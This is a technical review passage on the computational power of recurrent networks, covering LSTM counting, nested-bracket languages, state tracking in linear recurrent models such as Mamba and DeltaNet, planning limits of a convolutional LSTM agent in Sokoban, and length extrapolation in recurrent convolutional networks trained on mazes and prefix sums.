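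An LSTM can count in one entry of its memory cell, which follows the rule c' = f·c + i·g. Setting the gates f and i to 1 and the candidate g to +1 or −1 gives c' = c ± 1. These gate and candidate values are at the ends of their ranges, where the sigmoid and tanh functions level off, so the weights don't need to be precise. If the entry starts at 0, adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, it goes through 1, 2, 1, 0 on aabb.

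A plain recurrent network with ReLU can count too. A unit's value cannot go below 0, so one unit counts the a's, another counts the b's, and the output compares them. But Weiss and colleagues note that such networks are notoriously hard to train because their error signals tend to explode.

A plain network with tanh cannot count indefinitely in this way. If a unit adds 1 and then applies tanh, repeated steps from 0 give about 0.762, 0.943, 0.960 and 0.961. By the fourth step, successive counts are almost indistinguishable. Smaller steps postpone the problem, but every count still has to fit between −1 and 1.

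The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simplified version of the LSTM that many people treat as equivalent to it. Its update is h' = z·h + (1 − z)·g, where z is a gate and g is again between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the new content, so it can't leave this range. The LSTM can count because it can keep all of the old value and also add all of the new one, whereas the GRU uses a single gate for both, so keeping more of the old value means adding less of the new one.

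To see whether training finds these counters, Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with ten units. They used values of n up to 100 for aⁿbⁿ and up to 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters:

| Result | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | correct up to n = 256 | also accepts one b too many from n = 39 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | correct up to n = 100 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |
| Accuracy on random aⁿbⁿ tests | 100% | 87.0% |
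| Accuracy on random aⁿbⁿcⁿ tests | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The GRU's accuracy is worse than it looks. The symbol counts in each test string differed by at most four. If those differences were uniformly distributed, few of the strings belonged to the language, and rejecting every string would have scored about 80% on the first test and 96% on the second.

Plots of the LSTM's cell state show individual entries rising steadily during the a's and falling during the b's, so training did find a counter. The counter was slightly inaccurate because the gates never quite reached 0 or 1. An entry might rise by 0.99 per a and fall by 0.98 per b, and over a long string the difference added up to a whole symbol.

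Weiss and colleagues call LSTM counting "unbounded", but even a perfect counter that adds exactly 1 per symbol gets stuck at 2²⁴ in a 32-bit cell, and at 2,048 with standard 16-bit floating-point numbers. Counting to n takes about log₂ n bits, so the claim holds only if precision also grows, though slowly, with the length of the string. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) places the LSTM result in this setting. At strictly fixed precision, LSTMs and GRUs are both finite automata, but the LSTM can count much further with a mechanism that training can find.

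### Nested brackets

If a string has only one kind of bracket, a counter can check whether it is properly nested, as long as the network also detects if the count ever falls below zero. Two kinds are harder because the network has to store the order of the open brackets, which requires a stack. In `([)]`, for example, each kind balances by itself, but the square bracket closes too late.

Korsky and Berwick store this stack in a number and update it once per symbol. In their introductory version, `(` halves the number and `[` halves it and adds 1/2. The closing brackets reverse these steps. For the string `[[]()]`, the number, written in binary, changes like this:

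```
symbol read    start   [     [      ]     (      )     ]
number         0       0.1   0.11   0.1   0.01   0.1   0
```

This version is flawed because opening a round bracket on an empty stack leaves the number at 0. The full construction for two kinds of bracket therefore uses base 5 with only the digits 2 and 4, which leaves gaps like those in Siegelmann and Sontag's code. Further units record whether a wrong closing bracket has appeared. Six ReLU units are enough for any number of bracket types and any depth. The network takes only one step per symbol, so the construction does not assume unlimited time, but it still needs more precision for each open bracket.

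If the nesting depth has a limit, the language is regular and a fixed amount of memory is enough. Hewitt and colleagues worked out how much. With k kinds of bracket and up to m open at once, there are kᵐ possible sequences of m open brackets. The network must have a different state for each, since each requires different closing brackets. With d units of p bits, this means 2^(dp) ≥ kᵐ, or

d ≥ m log₂ k / p

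This holds however clever the update rule is. Hewitt and colleagues then constructed networks that come within a constant factor of it. A plain recurrent network needs 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m units and an LSTM needs half as many, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (Their networks generate strings instead of judging them, so at each step they must give every permitted next symbol at least some minimum probability and every other symbol less.)

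With 100,000 kinds of bracket, roughly the size of a vocabulary, and nesting up to depth 3, a direct translation of the automaton would need about 10²⁰ units, one per state. The LSTM construction needs 150. Hewitt and colleagues chose depth 3 because clauses in human language rarely nest more deeply. In a preliminary experiment, LSTMs of about the predicted size learned such languages from examples and extrapolated well. The same theory gives a depth at which any given network must fail, because each further level of nesting needs log₂ k more bits, where k is the number of kinds of bracket.

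### Linear recurrent models

An LSTM has to process a sequence in order, which makes training on long texts slow. Many recent language models therefore use a recurrence that is linear in the state:

h' = A(x)·h + B(x)

The matrix A and the vector B can depend on the input x in complicated ways, but each step only multiplies the state by A and adds B. Two consecutive steps therefore combine into one step of the same form, with matrix A₂A₁ and vector A₂B₁ + B₂. This lets a computer combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. To reduce the computation needed for the multiplications, the widely used Mamba design makes A diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. In the original version, the multipliers lie between 0 and 1.

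These models cannot compute parity for strings of every length. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Sarrof and colleagues. On a long run of 1s, the first layer updates each number h in its state by the same rule at every step, h' = ah + b, with a at least 0. A larger h therefore never leads to a smaller h', even after floating-point rounding. So if the first step raises the number, no later step can lower it, and vice versa. Because the number has finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input and stops changing for the same reason, and so on to the top. The model's output therefore stops changing too, but the correct answer alternates between odd and even with each additional 1.

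This proof depends on how the arithmetic handles overflow. With 8-bit integers that wrap around, 255 + 1 is 0, so addition no longer preserves order. Nowak and colleagues show that a diagonal model with non-negative multipliers can then recognise parity.

In floating point, a negative multiplier is enough to compute parity. Grazzi and colleagues use the rule h' = 1 − h for an input of 1 and h' = h for an input of 0, so the state switches between 0 and 1 each time the input is 1. They keep Mamba's design but extend its multipliers from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, which requires no extra computation.

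Counting modulo 3 is still impossible for a diagonal model, even with negative multipliers. Each rule now either preserves the order of the possible values or reverses it, and reversing twice restores the original order. The state can therefore settle into a cycle of two values under a constant input, but never a cycle of three. Stacking layers gives cycles of four, eight and so on. Nowak and colleagues prove that diagonal models can count only modulo powers of two, with floating-point numbers or with wrap-around integers. (Their abstract claims every even modulus for the integers, but the proof in their appendix rules out six, for example.)

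### Richer matrices and their price

To count modulo 3, the numbers in the state have to mix. DeltaNet, another linear design, uses matrices of the form

A = I − β·v·vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input. Such a matrix leaves everything perpendicular to v alone and multiplies the part along v by 1 − β. In the original design β is between 0 and 1, so this part can only shrink. Grazzi and colleagues prove that parity is out of reach for this design too. They let β go up to 2, where the matrix becomes a mirror reflection. A suitable reflection swaps two entries of the state.

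Any rearrangement of a list is a series of swaps. Suppose the model alternately swaps the first two and the last two entries of a three-entry state:

```
ABC   BAC   BCA   CBA   CAB   ACB   ABC
```

Alternating between two different swaps of three items takes them through all six possible arrangements and back to the start after six steps, so the state records the number of steps modulo 6, and therefore modulo 3. One DeltaNet layer can't do this under a constant input, because it would repeat the same swap at every step. Two layers can, because the first can alternate between two states, as it does for parity, and so determine which swap the second makes.

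A model can also multiply several such matrices within a single step. Grazzi and colleagues prove that, with enough matrices per step and enough layers, linear models can recognise every regular language at finite precision. However, the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of matrices, and in the worst case the proof needs a number of layers exponential in the number of automaton states. A non-linear recurrent network can recognise the same languages with one layer.

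Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is a standard hard case. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as the argument about fixed-depth circuits also assumes, no diagonal linear model of fixed depth can track them for sequences of every length, even if its precision grows with the logarithm of the length. The features that make a diagonal model easy to run in parallel also restrict it to computations that shallow circuits can perform.

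Nowak and colleagues point out that this impossibility assumes the update is still linear when it runs. If the hardware clamps every result to the range from −100 to 100, subtracting 100 and then adding it back turns −30 into 0, because the intermediate value of −130 is clamped to −100, but leaves 30 unchanged. This is the ReLU function, so a formula that looks linear can simulate any finite automaton on such hardware. But two steps no longer combine into one of the same form, so the processor must carry them out in order, and the model loses the parallelism it was designed for.

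### What linear models learn

All these theorems concern weights that someone could set by hand. Grazzi and colleagues also trained the models, on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. A score of 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and each figure is the best of three runs:

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
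| Mamba, original range | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, extended range | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, original range | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, extended range | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |
| sLSTM, a non-linear LSTM variant | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |

Training on parity succeeded in exactly the cases where a solution exists in theory. The second column shows that a model can fail to learn a solution it can represent. Modular arithmetic without brackets is a regular language, so an sLSTM can represent a perfect solution, but its best run scored only 0.787. The sLSTM's developers had reported a perfect score, which Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce. When brackets can be nested to any depth, the language is no longer regular, and every model did badly.

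The experiments on rearranging five objects gave similar results. When each input was a single swap, a one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task completely, while a five-layer version with the original range hardly generalised beyond the training length. When each input could be any rearrangement, which may take four swaps, no model got whole sequences right even at length 30, slightly below the training length of 32. Spreading each rearrangement over four input symbols gave the five-layer DeltaNet more steps to carry out the same swaps, and it then worked up to about 200 symbols, or 50 rearrangements.

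Grazzi and colleagues also trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the extended range. Training remained stable, and the models performed about as well overall as the originals. DeltaNet became better at predicting code and mathematical text, where tracking a changing state plausibly matters more, but its error on general validation text was slightly higher.

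## How much planning can a recurrent convolutional network do in principle?

In a recurrent convolutional network, each square of the board has its own part of the network's state, so the memory grows with the board. On a board of fixed size the network is still a finite automaton, but no single finite automaton can represent it on boards of every size. How much the network can compute depends on how far information travels in each layer, how many layers run before each move, and how much each square can store.

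### A grid of identical cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each using the same rule to compute its new state from the states in its neighbourhood. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review of neural cellular automata, traces the idea to work by John von Neumann and others in the 1940s. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life from 1970, in which each cell is dead (0) or alive (1). A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive.

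A small convolutional network can compute this rule exactly. Its 3 × 3 filter gives the eight neighbours weight 2 and the centre weight 1, which produces a sum s at every cell. The cell should be alive next exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7, and four ReLU units per cell are enough to test for that:

```
new state = ReLU(s - 4) - ReLU(s - 5) - ReLU(s - 7) + ReLU(s - 8)
```

A convolutional network that computes one step of the Game of Life can run the game by taking each output as its next input. Gilpin (2018), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, connected these networks to cellular automata in general, because both update all points at once, each from the values in its neighbourhood. One layer of 3 × 3 filters followed by layers of 1 × 1 filters can reproduce any rule for two-state cells with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods.

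Finding such weights by training is harder. *Generalization over different cellular automata rules* (2021) describes an experiment with networks of about the minimum size and larger ones. Training them to predict one or two steps ahead worked only if they were 2 to 10 times larger than necessary, and training them to predict three, four or five steps ahead failed completely.

The core of a DRC is nearly a cellular automaton too, with 192 numbers at each square, compared with one bit in the Game of Life. Each tick applies the same three layers at every square, so a square's new state depends on the old states of squares up to three away. Only pool-and-inject and the final dense layer connect distant squares directly.

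### Shortest paths by local updates

A local rule can find the shortest route through a maze. Suppose the target T always has the value 1 and walls always have the value 0. At each update, every other square takes 0.9 times the largest value among its four neighbours:

```
map         after 1         after 3          after 6
T . .       1   .9  0       1   .9  .81      1    .9   .81
# # .       #   #   0       #   #   .73      #    #    .73
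P . .       0   0   0       0   0   0        .53  .59  .66
```

The player at P is only two squares below the target, but the route has six moves, so the player's square keeps the value 0 until the sixth update. After that the values no longer change. The player can follow the shortest route by always stepping to the neighbour with the highest value.

This is a simple case of value iteration, a standard planning method. In general it computes

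V'(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of V at the next state) ]

for every state s, where a is an action, R is the immediate reward and γ is a discount factor, here 0.9. As *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) recounts, the values converge to the best achievable ones as the updates continue, but the method needs a model of the environment in advance.

Tamar and colleagues turned value iteration into a trainable network in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). Each action has its own channel. For example, the channel for "move right" can use a filter that multiplies the value of the square to the right by 0.9. The maximum over the channels becomes the new value at each square. The network repeats these two operations K times with the same weights, which amounts to K rounds of value iteration. Training sets the filters and the map of rewards.

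*Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that "move right" has to have the same effect at every square because the filters are the same everywhere. It should have no effect next to a wall, but the network can only discourage the player from walking into walls, by putting a low reward on them. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) also criticises the design for treating every action as available in every state.

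Guez and colleagues compared value iteration networks with DRC(3,3) on 32 × 32 mazes and on Sokoban. The table gives the share of levels solved after different amounts of training, measured in moves played:

| Network | Mazes, 1 million | Mazes, 10 million | Sokoban, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 80% | 97% | 56% |
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% | 99% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 3% | 90% | 92% |

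The built-in algorithm gave a large head start on mazes, where it fits the task, but did worst of the three on Sokoban. This is probably because a maze with a fixed target has one state per square, whereas a Sokoban position also includes the boxes. If all 64 squares of the playable area were free, four identical boxes and the player could be arranged in about 38 million ways. Full value iteration needs a value for each of these positions, but a value iteration network has only one value per square. A convolutional network that plans well in Sokoban must therefore use a more compact method, such as keeping a route for each box.

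### How far and how long DRC(3,3) can compute

Each 3 × 3 layer can carry information one square in any direction, including diagonally. DRC(3,3) runs nine such layers per action, and opposite corners of a 10 × 10 board are nine diagonal steps apart, so any square's state can influence any other's within one action. Information from the input image can travel further. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out that the encoder's filters and a gate's filter together act as a single 9 × 9 filter. The first layer therefore takes in squares up to about four away, and the remaining eight layers extend this to about twelve.

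Once every square is within reach, extra reach is of no use, but the amount of computation still matters. The path through a maze can be much longer than the maze is wide. The longest winding corridor of this simple kind that fits in the playable area has 35 squares:

```
##########
#P.......#
########.#
#........#
#.########
#........#
########.#
#T.......#
##########
##########
```

A network can check whether P and T are connected by marking P and spreading the mark to neighbouring open squares. One ConvLSTM layer can do one step of this. For each square, its output gate adds the marks on that square and its four neighbours, and subtracts 5 if the square is a wall. With large weights, the gate is close to 1 if the sum is positive and close to 0 otherwise, provided the other gates keep the cell's content constant. P and T are 34 moves apart, so the mark needs 34 layers to get from one to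 the other, or about four actions' worth of computation. Spreading marks from both ends at once halves this to 17 layers, or about two actions' worth.

These figures apply to one simple procedure. A faster one may exist, since the whole board is within reach after one action and much shallower circuits can decide reachability on large boards. The trained network extends its plans by less than one square per layer. On a 20 × 20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw its plans extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target in the first four steps, during which 36 layers run.

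The network can keep planning after the first move because its state carries over. An episode of 120 moves gives it 1,080 layers in sequence, which is plenty for tracing corridors but not for trying every way to assign and order the boxes. Four boxes can go to four targets in 24 ways, and the player can deliver them in 24 orders, which makes 576 combinations. Checking them one at a time would take 576 actions if each check took one action's worth of computation. The network therefore has to work on several boxes at once or ignore most combinations.

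Guez and colleagues also tested different ways to arrange nine layers per action. A single layer run nine times, DRC(1,9), did worse on Sokoban than DRC(3,3), although information travels equally far in both. Nine different layers run once each, DRC(9,1), learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but eventually solved more medium-difficulty levels (94% against 91.5%). DRC(9,1) has three times as many ConvLSTM weights as DRC(3,3) and three times as large a state.

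### How much it can remember

DRC(3,3) keeps a memory cell and a hidden state for each of its three layers, with 32 channels on 100 squares. That makes

2 × 3 × 32 × 100 = 19,200 numbers

or 614,400 bits if each number has 32 bits. The trained network certainly can't use all of these bits reliably, so this is an upper limit.

Breadth-first search, a standard way to solve a puzzle, examines all positions one move away, then all positions two moves away, and so on, and records those already seen. At one bit per position, the record for an open board would take 38 million bits, about 62 times the network's whole state. Walls reduce the number of positions, so the record may fit for a cramped level. Storing a plan of fifty moves takes only 100 bits, at two bits per move, so the state could in principle hold thousands of alternative plans.

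Pool-and-inject adds a fast but narrow connection by sending each layer's means and maxima to every square as only 32 numbers. This lets the network count features over the whole board, or signal to every square that a box is stuck somewhere. It could also send one object's position. If a channel held the object's column number at its square and zero elsewhere, the channel's maximum would be the column number. But 32 numbers per layer cannot describe the whole board, and they don't make the mark in the winding corridor spread faster. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. This fits the calculation that nine layers are enough to cross the board.

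### A computer made of boxes

As far as anyone knows, no method can solve all large Sokoban boards quickly. In *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, Culberson (1997) showed how to arrange walls and boxes so that a board simulates a Turing machine with a finite tape. The player can solve the board exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. Predicting whether such machines accept is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for Sokoban would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

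The construction restricts where the player can walk. Each passage contains boxes that start on or near their targets, and walking through it in a forbidden way leaves a box permanently stuck. Culberson uses four devices:

| Device | What the player can do without ruining the level |
|---|---|
| One-way passage | Walk from A to B, but never from B to A |
| Reverser | Walk from A to B, but only if a return from B to A follows later |
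| Pass-reset | Walk through once, which closes the passage; reopen it from a side entrance |
| Crossover | Walk straight across another corridor without turning into it |

Pass-resets store the contents of the machine's tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a block of corridors with one pass-reset for each symbol (0, 1 or blank), and only the one for the current symbol is open. The corridor by which the player enters the block represents the machine's internal state. The player has to leave the symbol area through the open pass-reset, which closes it and erases the symbol. The state and the symbol together determine which corridor comes next. Along that corridor, the player can open one device to write the new symbol and has to open another that leads to the next or previous block in the correct new state. One trip through a block therefore carries out one step of the machine.

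One box starts away from its target, in a corridor that the player can reach only if the machine accepts. From this corridor the player can also close all the devices still open on the tape, which puts the remaining boxes on their targets. If the machine never accepts, the box in the corridor never reaches its target. The board's size is proportional to the tape's length, and the number of moves in a solution is proportional to the input length plus the number of steps the machine takes.

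A machine with n tape cells can count through all 2ⁿ binary numbers before it accepts, so solving the corresponding board takes exponentially many moves. In *An exponential construction for Sokoban*, Potma set out to build such puzzles more directly, starting from an older design that lacked a proof.

### Committing to a move

A solution can be long without being hard to play. On Culberson's boards, nearly every move is forced, and the boxes store the state of the computation. A network that avoided a few local mistakes could play for exponentially many moves, and it would have exponentially many ticks to do so. Play becomes hard when the player has to make a choice whose consequences appear only after all those moves.

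Culberson's construction can be adapted to produce such a choice. For any problem in PSPACE, the board can encode a machine that always halts with the answer yes or no. The player starts in front of two one-way passages, labelled "yes" and "no", each of which leads into the machine in a different starting state. The machine computes the answer and accepts only if that answer matches the passage the player took. The board always has a solution, but the player has to take the right passage at the start and cannot go back.

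Suppose that one fixed network always took the right passage after a number of ticks that grew only polynomially with the size of the board. A computer can simulate each tick in polynomial time, provided the numbers in the network don't have too many digits. It could then solve any problem in PSPACE in polynomial time by building the corresponding board, running the network and checking which passage it took. So no such network exists unless P = PSPACE, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, but almost all complexity theorists believe they do.

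The argument depends on the deadline, because without it the player could walk back and forth in front of the two passages while the network went on computing. The argument also assumes a single network for all board sizes, so it applies to a convolutional core with an output that works at any size, but not directly to the complete DRC(3,3). Using a separate network of polynomial size for each board size would avoid the conclusion that P = PSPACE, but would imply another relation between complexity classes that theorists also consider very unlikely.

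### Memory without a deadline

If the network can run for any number of steps, its memory limits how much it can plan. Describing a position takes a few bits per square, and a convolutional network of finite precision has a fixed number of bits per square. It can therefore store a fixed number of positions at once, however large the board is.

Memory proportional to the area would be enough for a machine that always guessed right. It could guess one move after another, store only the current position and a count of the moves, and give up once the count exceeded the number of possible positions. For a machine that cannot guess, the standard method comes from a theorem that Walter Savitch proved in 1970. To find out whether position B can be reached from position A within 2ᵏ moves, the machine tries every position M as a halfway point and checks whether M can be reached from A, and B from M,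 within 2ᵏ⁻¹ moves each. It does both checks in the same way and reuses the memory of the first for the second. At any moment it stores only one halfway point for each level of halving. The number of levels and the memory needed for each halfway point both grow in proportion to the area, so the total memory grows with the square of the area.

A network with a fixed number of bits per square doesn't have enough memory to run Savitch's method on large boards. This does not prove that the network must fail, because a method that needs less memory might exist. It is an old open question whether guessing helps at all when memory is linear in the size of the input. If the precision of each number could grow in proportion to the board's area, the network would have enough memory for Savitch's method.

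On a 10 × 10 board, the quadratic memory requirement is small. With 38 million positions, 26 levels of halving are enough, and storing one 26-bit halfway point per level takes 676 bits. But trying every halfway point at every level would take about 10²⁰⁵ steps in the worst case. Breadth-first search is much faster but needs 38 million bits for its record of positions. On real boards, a network needs a method that falls between these two extremes in memory and time.

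### Boards of a fixed size

PSPACE-completeness describes how difficulty grows as boards get larger without limit, so it has no consequences for any finite set of boards. There are at most 7⁶⁴, or about 10⁵⁴, ways to fill the playable area of a Boxoban level, since each square is either a wall or one of six kinds of open square (with or without a target, and holding a box, the player or nothing). By universal approximation, a large enough convolutional network could store a table of the best move for each of these boards.

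DRC(3,3) is far too small to store a table of the best move in every position. Its 1.29 million weights hold about 41 million bits, enough to list the best move for about 20 million unrelated positions at two bits each. A single open board has almost twice that many positions. To play well, the network must use regularities that hold across positions, and how well it can do this depends on the levels it plays.

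Boxoban's levels differ from Culberson's. In his construction, no box ever moves more than one or two pushes from its target, and the boxes serve only to control where the player walks. Culberson notes that in popular puzzles, by contrast, boxes have to travel some distance to a few storage areas. The median solution length in Boxoban's standard training set is 30 moves. Taufeeque and colleagues computed shortest solutions with A\*, a search method that examines the most promising positions first. Their program estimated the remaining work from each box's distance to the nearest target. It took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

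A fixed amount of computation per move can still be a disadvantage on the hardest of these levels. In tests by Guez and colleagues, DRC(9,1) solved 80% of Boxoban's hard set in under 48 minutes. A tree search that used the small DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94% but took ten hours.

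## Do these networks learn procedures that carry over to larger problems?

Several groups have tested whether recurrent convolutional networks without a dense layer learn procedures that still work on larger problems. They trained the networks on small problems and then ran them for more iterations on larger ones.

### From small problems to larger ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) used three tasks. For prefix sums, the network receives a string of bits and has to output, at each position, the parity of all bits up to that point. For mazes, it receives a picture and has to mark the path from start to target. For chess puzzles, it has to mark the two squares of the best move. An answer counts only if it is completely right.

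Their recurrent networks have one convolutional layer, then a block of four layers that runs repeatedly, then three more layers. With ten iterations, the effective depth is 1 + 40 + 3 = 44 layers. The feedforward networks used for comparison have the same layout, but each repetition of the block has its own weights. At equal depth, the two kinds have the same receptive field.

On problems of the training size, both kinds solved over 99% of prefix sums and over 97% of mazes. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, likewise found almost no difference on mazes of the trained size, across a range of depths. A difference appeared on larger problems:

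| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Effective depth | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 40 bits | 48 | 35% | 23% |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 | 44 | 30% | 23% |

Extra iterations made the gap between recurrent and feedforward networks much wider. On prefix sums, recurrent networks passed 90% accuracy on strings longer than those in training. A maze network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and with five more iterations it solved over 70%. Depth alone does not explain this, because feedforward networks for prefix sums with up to 528 layers reached at most 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings.

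The gains on chess were modest. All chess boards have the same size, so the harder puzzles were those with a higher rating, which is based on how often people fail to solve them. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that this rating may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

### Overthinking

One of these maze networks, trained with six iterations, marked the correct path at the seventh and eighth iterations but got a few pixels wrong at the ninth. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this decay "overthinking" in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. The earlier study partly avoided it by using the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence. When Bansal and colleagues ran such networks for more iterations, accuracy on 13 × 13 mazes and 48-bit strings rose and then collapsed. Large problems need many iterations, so the same networks solved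 none of the 512-bit strings.

The older design has two weaknesses. The network receives the input only once, at the start, so its state holds the only copy of the problem, and every iteration can distort it. Training also scores the answer after a fixed number of iterations, so the network isn't rewarded for keeping a correct answer after that, and it can learn steps that work only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

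Bansal and colleagues feed the input in again at every iteration, which they call recall. They also change the training so that each step first runs the network for a random number of iterations, n, without computing gradients. The step then runs another random number, k, and adjusts the weights to improve the answer after those k iterations. The network therefore has to make progress from whatever state it is in, regardless of how many iterations have passed. The training objective is a weighted average of this "progressive loss" and the ordinary loss.

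A hand-written rule for prefix sums shows why both changes make sense. At each iteration, every position i sets its output to |xᵢ − yᵢ₋₁|, where xᵢ is its input bit and yᵢ₋₁ is the current output of its left neighbour (0 for the first position). On the input 1011, the output develops like this:

```
iteration    0       1       2       3       4
output       0000    1011    1110    1100    1101
```

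The rule needs the input at every iteration. But it reaches the correct answer from any starting output, because the first position is correct after one iteration, the second after two, and so on. Further iterations don't change the answer, and the same rule works for strings of any length.

### How far the improved networks extrapolate

With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 iterations solved over 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. Each iteration has five layers, including an added layer that merges the input with the state. Information moves one position per layer, so the last output cannot depend on the first bit until the 102nd iteration. The networks therefore needed about twice the minimum number of iterations.

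The networks were trained on 9 × 9 mazes and tested mainly on 59 × 59 mazes. Networks with both recall and the progressive loss solved 97% on average, those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall all failed. One network solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201. It got one pixel out of 166,464 wrong on another 20, and no more than seven wrong on any of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also show solutions of 801 × 801 mazes, which took 20,000 iterations, or about 100,000 layers in sequence. On chess, the two changes added only about four percentage points, but they also stopped the decay that other networks showed after about 70 iterations.

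Tests that interfered with a running network give better evidence of a general procedure than the scores do. Bansal and colleagues ran a network for 50 iterations, by which time it had solved a maze, and then set its whole state to zero. The network found the solution again. They also replaced the state for one maze with the state for another, and networks with recall returned to the solution for the maze in their input. On prefix sums, they flipped one input bit after the network had finished. Under the hand-written rule, a flip near the start takes longest to correct, because every later output has to change in turn. The trained networks also took longest to correct early flips, and their recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved later in the input.

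Networks that solve problems of one size can still fail on larger ones. One side experiment used a different training objective, which penalised long running times. Its networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

### Unreliable training and Lipschitz constraints

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained the network with recall on prefix sums 30 times, each time from different random weights. Only two runs scored above 90% on 512 bits. These networks had 32 channels, while Bansal and colleagues used 400, so the result does not contradict the earlier 97%. Wider networks were more likely to reach a low training error, but their error jumped sharply during training and sometimes became infinite.

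Bear and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of the state, which the design does not limit. The spectral norm of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which they can stretch an input, and it was typically above 1 in the trained networks. If a state starts at size 1 and grows by 10% per iteration, it is only about 17 times larger after 30 iterations, so training may go well. After about 930 iterations, it exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number.

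Their remedy is to make each iteration a contraction. For a fixed input, if c is the function that turns one state into the next, then any two states v and w must satisfy

‖c(v) − c(w)‖ ≤ K‖v − w‖, with K < 1

The smallest K for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. Since any two states move closer together at every iteration, all starting states lead to the same final state. To achieve this, Bear and colleagues divide each layer's weights by their spectral norm. They also replace the shortcut connections, which add a block's output B(x) to its input x, with weighted averages (1 − γ)x + γB(x). These steps control K only approximately, and the researchers aim for a value just below 1. With K = 0.5, a signal that needs twenty iterations to cross the board would shrink to about a millionth of its size.

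With these constraints, 28 of 30 runs passed 90%. The new design also differs from the old one in its activation function and several smaller features. In a comparison of five networks per version, changing only the activation function improved the old design, so the constraints probably don't explain all of the improvement.

A contraction guarantees that the network settles, but it may settle on a wrong answer. When Bear and colleagues trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the reported maze tests go from 17 × 17 to 33 × 33. They also tried the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With random symmetric distances and 15 cities, the number used in training, the network's tours were 40% longer than those found by always going to the nearest unvisited city. With 30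 cities they were 72% longer, though still far better than random tours.

### Mazes that differ in more than size

The program that made the mazes for these studies starts with a grid of closed cells. It tunnels at random from cell to unvisited cell, backs up when stuck, and stops when it has visited them all. It never opens a wall between two cells it has already visited, so the maze is a tree, with no loops and exactly one route between any two cells. In the standard dataset, the start is always at a dead end.

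Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed both features. They tested DT-Net, which Bansal and colleagues had published, and an implicit network called PI-Net. An implicit network takes its answer from a state that another iteration would leave unchanged.

| Change to the mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
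| Larger, up to 99 × 99 | 100% solved | near perfect up to 59 × 59, then declining |
| Start at any open square, 9 × 9 | 72% solved | 94% solved |
| Loops added | steep decline | nearly the same decline |

DT-Net's perfect score across maze sizes took 3,000 iterations and is based on 100 mazes per size. Moving the start made DT-Net fail on more than a quarter of the mazes at the size it was trained on. More iterations did not help, and the share of failures stayed about the same on larger mazes. Accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours. Some wrong solutions were off by one or two pixels, and others lacked long stretches of the path.

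Knutson and colleagues also ran the networks for thousands of iterations and found that PI-Net always settled into a single state. DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two states, and on some larger mazes between two loops of states, while its answer stayed correct. A program that halts only when the state stops changing may therefore never halt with DT-Net. Bansal and colleagues had attributed their networks' stability to convergence to a single state, but this finding contradicts that explanation for DT-Net.

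### Filling dead ends

DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops do have a pattern, and it points to a known procedure called dead-end filling. The procedure treats any open square with only one open neighbour as a dead end, unless it is the start or the target, and turns it into wall. It repeats this until no dead ends remain. Here S is the start, T the target, # a wall and x a filled square:

```
maze         round 1      round 2      round 4
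S . . . .    S . . . .    S . . . .    S . . x x
# # . # .    # # . # .    # # . # x    # # . # x
. . . # .    x . . # x    x x . # x    x x . # x
# # . # #    # # . # #    # # . # #    # # . # #
. . . . T    x . . . T    x x . . T    x x . . T
```

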